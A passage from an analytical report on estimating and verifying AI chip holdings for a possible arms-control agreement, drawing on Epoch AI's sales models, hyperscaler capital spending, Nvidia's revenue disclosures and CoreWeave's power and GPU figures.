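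Epoch AI's split assigns about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, while Huang said $100 billion. At $25,000 a chip, $126 billion would mean 5 million Hoppers, which is too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 a chip, it would mean 4.2 million. Epoch AI lists several possible causes of the discrepancy, including heavy rounding by Huang, server revenue and L40 sales, but has not settled on one.

The close match for Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia's figure helped to set the model's prices and so can't confirm them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January its programmers found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than they intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised the price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been. The Blackwell comparison is the better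 test, and there the model was 15% off.

Neither comparison covers the chips Nvidia made for China. For the H20, the closest thing to a check is a Reuters report that analysts estimated 2024 shipments at about 1 million chips, worth over $12 billion. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for that year total 963,000, but Epoch AI used the same report as evidence for its H20 price, so the two figures were likely to agree.

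Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a more independent check, which compares the silicon wafers, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that the estimated chips would have needed with industry estimates of supply. If the chips needed more memory than the three memory manufacturers could have made, the chip count would be too high. This check does not depend on Nvidia's prices, though the supply figures are mostly estimates too.

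### Chips without a published revenue line

Nvidia's compute revenue is unusually informative. For most other AI chips, analysts have to either estimate the revenue before dividing it by price, or estimate the number of chips without using revenue.

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys. It gets them through Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders their manufacture from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024, and its executives said that 65–70% of its AI chip revenue came from custom processors. Meta, the other main customer, disclosed spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives about $12 billion for 2025.

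Epoch AI then estimates the price of each TPU from the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging, and remaining hardware and assembly. A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600–5,500 to make. To get the price, Epoch AI divides the cost by one minus Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at 50–65%. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the TPUv7's price is $12,000, and outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

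Google has used several generations of TPU at once, and the mix affects capacity far more than it affects the count. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly production moves to new generations and lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. These changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and its estimate of their capacity in H100e by 36%.

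This method is getting harder to apply. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began shipping a chip for OpenAI in 2026. Google and Broadcom have also decided to sell TPUs directly to outside companies such as Anthropic. Epoch AI cites an HSBC forecast that Google will account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, down from an estimated 90% or so in 2025. Analysts would then have to subtract more revenue for other customers.

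Indirect estimates can be very wrong, as one for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million of them. It started from two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi, where satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested there were about 1 million chips, and then judged what share of all Trainium2s these sites held. Epoch AI noted in its data that month that it was relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The earlier estimate had included 1.1 million chips that did not exist, or more than 700,000 H100e.

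Among Amazon's AI chips, only Trainium2 now has an estimate based on the company's own count. Estimates of the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips deployed in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million. Epoch AI left the newer Trainium3 out of its February 2026 model for lack of evidence.

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from ordinary server processors. For 2024, it disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion, and that the main Instinct model brought in over $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI interpolates between such figures. Fewer figures are available for 2025, so Epoch AI estimates that Instinct made up 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion data-centre revenue in the second quarter, or $0.8–1.3 billion. To estimate the number of chips, it then divides Instinct revenue by prices ranging from about $10,000 for older models to $30,000 for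 the newest.

**Huawei.** Epoch AI estimates the number of Huawei's Ascend chips by combining other analysts' estimates, not by modelling revenue. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips and the research firm Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave only 200,000. Epoch AI uses 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives the most detail, and suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI converts the 800,000 into 530,000 H100e. The Commerce Department's figure would be about 150,000 H100e even if every chip were the faster 910C. Huawei has not published the 910C's speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed.

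**Cambricon**, a smaller Chinese designer, publishes the number of chips it makes and sells, as an inspector would want every company to do. In 2025 it made 127,673 and sold 117,436. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves 110,232 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. Epoch AI needs revenue only to estimate the number of small chips. The speed of the Siyuan 590 is less certain than the count. At Epoch AI's estimate of 0.26 H100e each, the Siyuan 590s sold that year equalled about 29,000 H100e.

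In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI expresses most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and least in its Trainium estimates. Amazon has since given a figure for Trainium2, so the Huawei estimates now look weaker than those for Trainium. Epoch AI calls the intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled". It is awkward for an agreement between the United States and China that the data are poorest for Huawei, because its chips would make up a large part of what China had to declare.

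### The world total

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing capacity.

The world total in H100e was also about 20 million, which makes the two measures easy to confuse. They match only because slower and faster chips balance out. Google had received about 2.3 million TPU v5e chips by the end of 2024, equal to only 450,000 H100e, while Blackwell chips, which are faster than an H100, make up the difference. The H100e total is already growing faster than the chip count as newer chips replace older ones. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous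 quarter. Their total capacity doubled to about 2 million H100e, so each TPU averaged about 2.5 H100e.

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, whose sales database was updated on 24 November 2026, reports that the capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity in existence grew 2.6 times in the latest year. If it kept growing at that rate after the end of 2025, the world would have had about 41 million H100e by the end of September 2026. This rough projection suggests that half of all the capacity ever sold may be less than a year old. Errors in the price of the newest chips therefore matter most, and those chips have the shortest price record. Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, by the end of July 2026, so Epoch AI will soon need a price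 range for that too.

These totals also leave out some AI chips. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Microsoft has a chip called Maia, Intel has sold some of its Gaudi chips, and start-ups such as Cerebras sell theirs in unknown numbers. Epoch AI thinks all the designers it doesn't cover probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the total were 20 million H100e, that could be up to about 2 million. If owners declared these chips but the sales estimate left them out, they could hide a shortfall in declared Nvidia chips. Comparing sales with declarations separately for each designer would prevent this.

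## What does capital spending reveal about the chips a company holds?

A worldwide sales estimate can show that owners have declared too few chips, but not which owner left them out. To find out, an inspector needs a separate estimate of how many chips each company bought. The five hyperscalers are the obvious place to begin, since they own most of the world's AI computing capacity and all publish their capital spending.

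### What the companies publish

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Microsoft's figure for the same quarter was $45.2 billion, as Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports. The figures for the other three in the table below cover whole years:

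| Company | Capital spending | Period | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Buys its own TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Includes some leased buildings |
| Amazon | About $175 billion or more | 2026, inferred | Includes warehouses and its own Trainium chips |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026, forecast | Some sites have outside co-owners |
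| Oracle | About $35 billion | Year to November 2025 | Leases its buildings, so mostly equipment |

Herrera puts the combined expected 2026 spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion. Alphabet's plan implies up to $205 billion, Microsoft had forecast about $175 billion, and Meta expects up to $145 billion. Subtracting these three amounts from the total gives Amazon's figure.

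None of the five reports spending on AI chips separately. Microsoft comes closest, giving investors a rough split between short-lived assets, mainly processors and other equipment, and long-lived ones such as buildings. *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese news report from 财联社, puts the short-lived share at about 75% in the latest quarter and about 66% in the three quarters before it. A year earlier it was half.

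Microsoft's total capital spending rose 30% in a year, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion, but its spending on short-lived assets rose by more than 90%, from about $17.5 billion to $33.9 billion. The total alone therefore greatly understates the growth in equipment spending.

Even the short-lived part of Microsoft's capital spending does not all go to AI chips. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that it includes ordinary processors and reflects higher memory and storage costs, so some of the increase bought no extra hardware. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that a year earlier it also covered replacements for worn-out servers and networking equipment.

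Leases make companies' capex totals harder to compare. Under a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase, Microsoft counts a building's value as capex when the lease starts, even though it pays the rent over many years. Converge Digest attributes $11.1 billion of Microsoft's spending in the September 2025 quarter to new leases, almost a third of the total. Oracle, by contrast, told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment, because leases cover the land, buildings and power, and it pays for these only once the data centres are ready. A billion dollars of Oracle's capex therefore probably buys more chips than a billion of Microsoft's.

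Capex doesn't include every chip a company holds. Google now sells complete TPU systems to other companies, and a company normally records goods it intends to sell as inventory. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo notes that Alphabet's results don't explain the increase, but unsold TPU systems could account for much of it. Google would have to declare those chips while it held them, but they wouldn't appear in its capex.

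Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. An inspector would therefore have to adjust its figures for jointly owned sites, such as Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, before comparing them with declared holdings.

### How Epoch AI divides Nvidia's sales

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to each hyperscaler, so Epoch AI combines evidence from Nvidia's remarks about its big customers as a group, analysts' estimates for each company, and capital spending.

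Nvidia told investors several times in 2025 that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and uses "hyperscalers" for those four plus Meta. It also assumes that the remarks cover chips bought through server makers, which is very likely because they are meant to show investors how much Nvidia depends on a few buyers. But Nvidia has to estimate these indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data.

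In late 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought that year. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue.

| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia chips bought in 2024 | Omdia's figure as a revenue share | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 18% | 21% |
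| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 8.4% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 7.4% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 6.3% | 8% |
| Oracle | not estimated | 125,000 | 4.7% | about 5% |

The figures in the last column are higher because they leave out gaming and other products that hyperscalers don't buy. Data-centre sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so a customer that accounted for 9.5% of total revenue accounted for about 11% of data-centre revenue.

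The two sets of estimates are less independent than the table suggests. Omdia counted chips, and Epoch AI converted the counts into revenue shares, scaling them so that the five buyers' shares added up to 45%. It chose that total to be consistent with Bloomberg's, so only the relative sizes of the shares are independent evidence. Omdia's total for Nvidia's sales was also well below Epoch AI's own, possibly because Omdia's covered only part of the year.

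Meta's own plans suggest a larger share. In January 2024, it said it would buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia later estimated it bought. That would have been about 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million Hoppers Nvidia sold, but Meta never confirmed that it bought them.

Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5–10% less per server than neoclouds. If hyperscalers buy half the chips at a 10% discount, they pay 90% of the full price while the average buyer pays 95%, so they get about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. With a 5% discount, the factor is 1.03. Epoch AI raises its hyperscaler chip counts accordingly.

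### Comparing the shares with capex

Nvidia's sales grew so fast in 2025 that estimates of each buyer's share for 2024 might no longer have held. Epoch AI therefore checked the shares it assumed for Microsoft and Meta, which get most of their AI chips from Nvidia. It multiplied each share by Nvidia's data-centre revenue and compared the result with the company's capital spending.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue for fiscal 2026, which almost coincides with calendar 2025, was $193.7 billion. With rounded capex figures, the calculation looks like this:

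| Company and assumed share | Implied spending on Nvidia | Capex in 2025 | Nvidia's part of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta at 11% | $21.3 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
| Meta at 13% | $25.2 billion | $72 billion | 35% |
| Microsoft at 21% | $40.7 billion | $110 billion | 37% |

Epoch AI found that the ratio rose quickly through 2023 for both companies and reached about 30% in 2024. At a constant 11% share, Meta's ratio would have slipped in 2025 while its capex was growing rapidly, presumably because of AI. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%, which makes the ratio grow. Microsoft's ratio already looked reasonable at a 21% share, so Epoch AI left that share unchanged.

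The adjustment is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Meta could have spent an unusually large part of its 2025 budget on land, buildings and power for chips that would arrive later. It also has other sources of AI chips. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, and it has its own MTIA chips.

A second approach, which tries to estimate Nvidia purchases directly from capex, gave about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Epoch AI regards these results as consistent with the analysts' estimates and has not developed the approach into a full model. Taken at face value, the results would leave Meta's initial figure unchanged and lower Microsoft's by three percentage points.

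Differences of this size matter for a limit on stockpiles. Two percentage points of Nvidia's fiscal 2026 compute revenue would buy about 80,000 to 100,000 GB200s at Epoch AI's prices, and three points would buy about 115,000 to 150,000. Capital spending can't show which of these figures is right, so it couldn't reveal that a company had hidden that many chips.

Suppose Meta had bought 13% of Nvidia's output but declared only enough chips for 11%. Its declaration would imply that 30% of its capital spending went to Nvidia instead of 35%. Meta could say it had spent the rest on buildings, and the published total would not contradict it. A split like Microsoft's would leave less room for that explanation, but Meta could still say it had spent the money on memory or networking.

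### Why Google and Amazon resist the test

Google's capital spending was about $90 billion in 2025. It paid Broadcom $12–13 billion for TPUs, and Epoch AI thinks the data centres built around them probably cost several times that in total. So although Google spent more than Meta overall, it could easily have spent less with Nvidia, as the analysts' estimates suggest.

Google's capital spending (capex) is consistent with a wide range of Nvidia purchases. Epoch AI estimates that Google bought about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre output in 2025, worth about $17 billion, or 19% of Google's capex. Buying 5% of that output would have taken 11% of capex, and buying 15% would have taken 32%. None of these shares is implausible, because Google buys two kinds of AI chip and doesn't publish how it divides its spending between them.

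Amazon's chip holdings are even harder to estimate from its capital spending. It has the highest capital spending of the five, but a large minority of the published total goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and it also has its own Trainium chips.

For Amazon and Google, Epoch AI relies more on press reports of orders. The Information reported in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. Ten billion dollars is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025, and it excludes any other Nvidia chips each company bought. The companies later cancelled or delayed some orders because the racks overheated, so $10 billion isn't a firm minimum. Still, Epoch AI thinks the reports mostly rule out a share of 5% or less for either Amazon or Google. It also doubts that either reached 15%, because that would leave too little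 for Microsoft and Meta.

Nvidia's group figures also constrain the estimates. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google together accounted for about 37% of its data-centre revenue, and Oracle for less than 8%. If large cloud companies made up 50% in 2025, the four together must have gained at least five percentage points. Epoch AI assigned part of the increase to Oracle and part to Amazon and Google, which ended at about 9% each. Epoch AI fitted these shares to the total, so an inspector couldn't use the total to check them.

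### How Oracle fits in

Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had capex in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, with Oracle spending $35 billion. If their Nvidia purchases followed the same ratio, Oracle would account for about 6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this estimate to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings, which should leave a larger share of its capex for chips. At 7.5%, Oracle would have spent about $14.5 billion with Nvidia, or just over 40% of its capex, which is a higher proportion than at Microsoft or Meta.

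Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, contained about 100,000 Blackwell chips by September 2025, or 250,000 H100e. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of that year, so about half would have gone to Abilene. That seems plausible, since OpenAI was Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only one.

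Capex limits how many chips a company could have bought, so it is more useful for rejecting claims that are too high. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200s for Abilene. Oracle's entire capex for the year to November 2025 was $35 billion, and racks holding that many chips should cost only about $20 billion. The $40 billion may have covered a larger site or non-computing equipment, but Oracle had not spent that much on Nvidia hardware for one project. But a company hiding chips would declare too few, and an upper limit on its purchases doesn't reveal that.

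### Nvidia's hyperscale revenue line

In May 2026, Nvidia began publishing a split of its data-centre revenue that outsiders previously had to piece together (*Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). One category, "Hyperscale", covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other covers AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Gizmodo read the change as an attempt to show investors that Nvidia doesn't depend too much on a few giant customers. Jensen Huang said it would help investors understand the business.

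Nvidia's hyperscale revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $60.1 billion of a $107.6 billion total, or 56%, according to secwatch.observer's summary. Hyperscale revenue had grown 71% in a year. Over nearly the same period, Alphabet's capex grew 114% and Microsoft's grew 30%, while Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets grew more than 90%. Because these growth rates differ so much, capex gives no simple way to divide Nvidia's total among its customers.

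The totals for 2025 don't match closely either, and they shouldn't be expected to. Nvidia's original table, published in May, implies $105.6 billion of hyperscale revenue in fiscal 2026. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle spent about $307 billion on capex in 2025, and Amazon spent more than Microsoft, which spent $110 billion. So Nvidia's hyperscale revenue was at most about a quarter of the five companies' capex. The rest paid for things such as buildings, warehouses, power equipment and other suppliers' chips.

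The new revenue line would be most useful for checking the companies in it as a group. If Nvidia published the list of those companies, inspectors could add up the Nvidia chips they declared and compare the total with the number estimated from the revenue. But the list can change, as it did within three months.

Nvidia said in its results for the quarter to January 2026 that hyperscalers made up "slightly over 50%" of data-centre revenue. This agrees with the May table, which shows $33.8 billion of $62.3 billion, or 54%. In August, Nvidia published a new version showing $42.2 billion, or 68%, for the same quarter. Nvidia explained in a note that it had moved one company into the hyperscale group because that company's business model had changed, and had recalculated earlier quarters to match. The extra $8.4 billion was that company's purchases in the January quarter, not additional chip sales.

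| Quarter ending | Nvidia's statement at the time | May 2026 table | August 2026 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | About 45%, cloud providers | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | About 50%, large cloud providers | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | Just under 50%, large cloud providers | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | About 50%, large cloud providers | 58% | 59% |
| January 2026 | Slightly over 50%, hyperscalers | 54% | 68% |

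Two rows of the May table appear to conflict with Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's terms, in which the hyperscalers are the same cloud companies plus Meta. For July 2024 and April 2025, the table shows a smaller share for the hyperscalers than Nvidia had reported for cloud providers alone. Nvidia may have counted more cloud companies at the time, or changed how it traces sales made through server makers. Over all of fiscal 2026, however, the hyperscalers' share in the table is 54.5%, close to the "over 55%" that Epoch AI had estimated for the five companies before the table came out.

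Webull reports that Nvidia hasn't named the company it moved. Channelchek's *Nvidia’s Quiet Growth Engine Is Now Orbiting the Earth* says Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management thinks it is SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. That would fit the change of business model, because SpaceX has begun selling computing capacity to Anthropic. Munster's figures fit less well, because he put SpaceX at around 3% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, while the difference between the two tables is $5.2 billion, or just over 6%.

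Nvidia inadvertently revealed one customer's purchases over nine quarters, totalling $29.5 billion, when it revised the table. If the customer is SpaceX, we can use these figures to check an estimate of its chip holdings, which is rarely possible. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's two large data centres held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on how much of them was operating and on company statements about the chips inside. The tables imply purchases of $15.9 billion from February 2024 to October 2025, or about $29,000 per H100e including networking, which is a believable price for a mixture of Hoppers and Blackwells. Adding the $8.4 billion for the January quarter would raise the price to $44,000, which is too high, but many of the chips bought that quarter had probably not been switched on by the end of December.

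### CoreWeave's chips and megawatts

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the best-documented buyer of AI chips. Before listing its shares in 2025, it disclosed how many GPUs it had and how much electrical capacity:

| End of year | GPUs disclosed | Capacity disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |
| 2025 | none | 850 megawatts |

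Epoch AI estimates the missing GPU count from the years that have both GPU and power figures. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each, and the rest of the power goes to other equipment in and around the servers. Epoch AI's separate estimate from server specifications is 1,454 watts per GPU, about 1% lower.

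CoreWeave then added 490 megawatts in 2025, enough for about 333,000 H100s or 217,000 B300s, a Blackwell chip that needs about 2,258 watts including its share of the other equipment. To estimate the actual mix, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the various models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and allows for a delay between purchase and installation. It estimates that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, with an interval of 237,000 to 258,000. That brings the deployed fleet to about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

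Epoch AI puts CoreWeave's total at the end of 2025 at about 520,000 chips, or 852,000 H100e, including chips it had bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI's explanation gives the number of uninstalled chips as 79,000, which would make the total 576,000, but this appears to be a mistake. CoreWeave would need about 79,000 chips for its whole expansion in early 2026, and Epoch AI meant to count only those needed in the first five weeks or so.

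Epoch AI checks the fleet count against CoreWeave's revenue. It assumes that a Hopper rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers use 80% of the capacity. The fleet would then have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, within 4% of the actual $5.1 billion. This supports the count but doesn't confirm it to within 4%, because the rents and the usage rate are rounded assumptions. A fleet 10% smaller would earn the same amount if rents were 11% higher.

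Another check uses the Abilene data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the estimate for its deployed fleet. Epoch AI produced both estimates with similar assumptions about power use, so this check is less independent than the one using revenue.

These records are much better evidence than a hyperscaler's capex, but both kinds of check depend on chips being in use, because GPUs in a warehouse earn no rent and use no electricity. CoreWeave would still have had to pay for them, so evidence of such a reserve would have to come from its purchases.

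### The quarter with no named owner

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own about 60% of the computing capacity in Nvidia chips and that xAI owns at least 3%. CoreWeave and the Chinese buyers that Nvidia supplied officially hold part of the rest, which leaves roughly a quarter without a named owner. Nvidia chips make up about two-thirds of the world's roughly 20 million H100e, so that quarter is around 3.3 million H100e, or about four times CoreWeave's fleet.

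Much of it probably belongs to ordinary businesses. There are at least dozens of neoclouds, and they may own more than half of it. Nvidia attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects that build up a country's own computing capacity. Governments promote these projects, but companies usually own them, and many of those companies are neoclouds outside the United States. In September 2025, Tesla disclosed training capacity equivalent to 120,000 H100s. In principle, an inspector could check such owners one by one, but many are private and don't publish their capital spending.

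Customers other than hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion in the October quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2026 that these customers would make up roughly half of the company's data-centre business, according to Fortune (2026). The group includes CoreWeave and other known companies, but also the small clouds and resellers that outsiders know least about.

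Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia hasn't credited any chips diverted to China to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. The assumption is reasonable, since a large American cloud company would risk a great deal for little gain by reselling scarce chips illegally. But capital spending is too imprecise a measure of chip purchases to confirm it. If a server maker falsely told Nvidia that a few thousand GPUs were for Microsoft, the discrepancy would be far too small to notice in Microsoft's accounts.

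The assumption also applies only to smuggling. A government that wanted a secret reserve at home wouldn't need a reseller. It could ask a large cloud company to buy the chips and leave them out of its declaration, and Nvidia would correctly count them among its sales to hyperscalers.

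## Why do chips sold and chips installed differ when nothing is hidden?

Even if every owner declared honestly, Nvidia would have sold more chips than data centres were running. Some would be on a server maker's factory floor, some in a buyer's warehouse and some on a scrapheap. An inspector has to allow for these chips before treating the rest of the difference as suspicious. If the allowance is too large, though, an owner could keep undeclared chips without the difference looking suspicious.

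### From sale to installation

Nvidia often books a sale when the chip has only reached a server maker. Epoch AI notes that installation can then take weeks or months more. Nvidia already attributes these chips to the hyperscalers that ordered them, so Epoch AI's ownership estimates may be too high in any given quarter. Microsoft, for example, could therefore declare fewer chips than outsiders expected without hiding any.

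The best public evidence on the length of the delay comes from CoreWeave, whose investor presentations for the first two quarters of 2025 indicated a three-month lag between buying GPUs and earning money from them. The timing of the B200 launch is consistent with this. Nvidia first booked substantial B200 revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and CoreWeave made racks with these chips generally available in February 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes a lag of one quarter for early 2025, which it shortens to 0.8 quarters for the third quarter and 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) for the fourth.

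The five-week figure is less certain than the three-month one. CoreWeave's managers said they had deployed over 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips "within weeks" of getting access to the data centres, but Nvidia may have booked the sales before CoreWeave had access. Epoch AI also argues that CoreWeave could not afford to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. That is a good argument about a company that borrows to buy chips and rents them out, but it wouldn't apply to a government that wanted to keep chips in reserve.

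To convert a lag into chips, multiply it by the rate of sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If 83% of that was compute revenue, as in recent years, and the average chip cost $43,500, the middle of Epoch AI's range for the GB300, the calculation is:

$107.6 billion × 0.83 = $89.3 billion of compute revenue

$89.3 billion ÷ $43,500 = 2.05 million chips a quarter, or about 158,000 a week

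Five-week lag: 5 × 158,000 = 790,000 chips

One-quarter lag: 13 × 158,000 = 2.05 million chips

Epoch AI's full price range gives 700,000 to 900,000 chips for five weeks. The newest chips add some uncertainty. Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of the quarter's revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If a Rubin chip cost 50% more than a GB300 (an invented figure), the counts would be about 6% lower.

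At roughly 2.5 H100e each, 790,000 Blackwell chips equal about 2 million H100e. That is 20 times the 100,000 H100e that could exceed the draft treaty's training limit in under three hours, and all of these chips could be in transit to honest buyers.

Part of this difference cancels out if the check covers a fixed period. Suppose it compares chips sold since October 2025 with every chip that owners declare they have switched on since then. Chips that Nvidia sold shortly before the start date would be declared but not counted as sales, which would offset some of the chips still on their way at the end. With a constant five-week lag, about 380,000 chips were on their way in October 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was less than half as large. The remaining error would be the growth in that number since then, about 410,000 chips. The error would be even smaller if owners had to declare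 chips from the day they bought them, because the lag would then include only the time at the server maker and in transit.

### Nvidia's own stock

Nvidia's inventory has grown quickly. It was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026 and $31.6 billion in July, as Nvidia (2026) reported. By October it had reached $39.7 billion, an increase that Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) attributes to preparations for Rubin. Most of it isn't finished chips, as the latest available breakdown, from Nvidia's July report, shows:

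| Inventory, $ billion | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| Work in process | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Finished goods | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Total | 21.4 | 31.6 |

Nvidia's total inventory rose by almost half while its finished goods fell. Raw materials and work in process made up 78% of the inventory, up from 42% a year earlier. *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) explains that Nvidia was buying scarce memory well ahead of Rubin's launch.

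These figures are at cost, so dividing them by a chip's selling price would undercount the chips. They are better compared with the cost of the goods Nvidia sold in the July quarter, which was $24.1 billion. Finished goods were 28% of that, or less than four weeks of sales. If they contained the same mix of products as the quarter's sales, they included about 480,000 AI chips. Work in process may also include some working GPUs that Nvidia had not yet mounted on boards.

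An inspector who estimates sales from revenue should not subtract this stock, because Nvidia has not sold it yet. Subtracting it would let about 480,000 chips go missing unnoticed.

Comparing chips sold with chips installed requires an allowance for stock at server makers, but the number of chips in that stock isn't public. Nvidia's receivables, the money customers owe it, are not a reliable guide because they depend on when customers pay. They were $33.4 billion in October 2025, or 53 days of sales, according to Boardroom Alpha. Insider gives $81 billion a year later, which works out at about 64 days. Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year to pay for large data-centre projects, so a chip can be running long before its owner has paid for it. The rise in days of sales could therefore reflect slower installation, easier credit or both.

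### Chips waiting for power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips it could not use. When a host asked about a possible surplus of computing capacity in the next two or three years, Nadella replied that the biggest problem was power, and that without buildings near a power supply "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). He added, "In fact, that is my problem today" (Redmond Magazine, *Generation AI*, 2025). Microsoft was short of what he called "warm shells", buildings with power and other infrastructure ready for servers.

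TechRadar kept Nadella's words "you may actually have" in its headline but dropped them in the article, where the remark sounds more like a report of a known stockpile. The remark is good evidence that a hyperscaler can own chips that aren't running, but it can't be used to estimate how many, because Nadella gave no number and did not say which data centres were affected.

It also bore on a wider dispute over whether Nvidia had sold more chips than data centres had the power to run. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell chips, which Huang counted as 6 million GPUs. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2,080 watts per B200, including its share of the servers and other equipment, 3 million chips would need about 6.2 gigawatts. That was more than ten times CoreWeave's entire capacity at the time, 590 megawatts. Anyone who took the 6 million to be whole chips would have looked for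 12.5 gigawatts and found a large shortage, mostly because they had counted each chip twice.

Nvidia said that demand exceeded supply. In November 2025 it announced that cloud GPUs were sold out. It also told investors that its installed chips were fully utilised, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, which lists power and financing among the constraints on supply. This doesn't settle the dispute, because installed chips can be fully utilised while others sit in a warehouse, and a shortage of buildings would cause both. Nvidia warned in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that a shortage of data centres, energy or capital could reduce future revenue.

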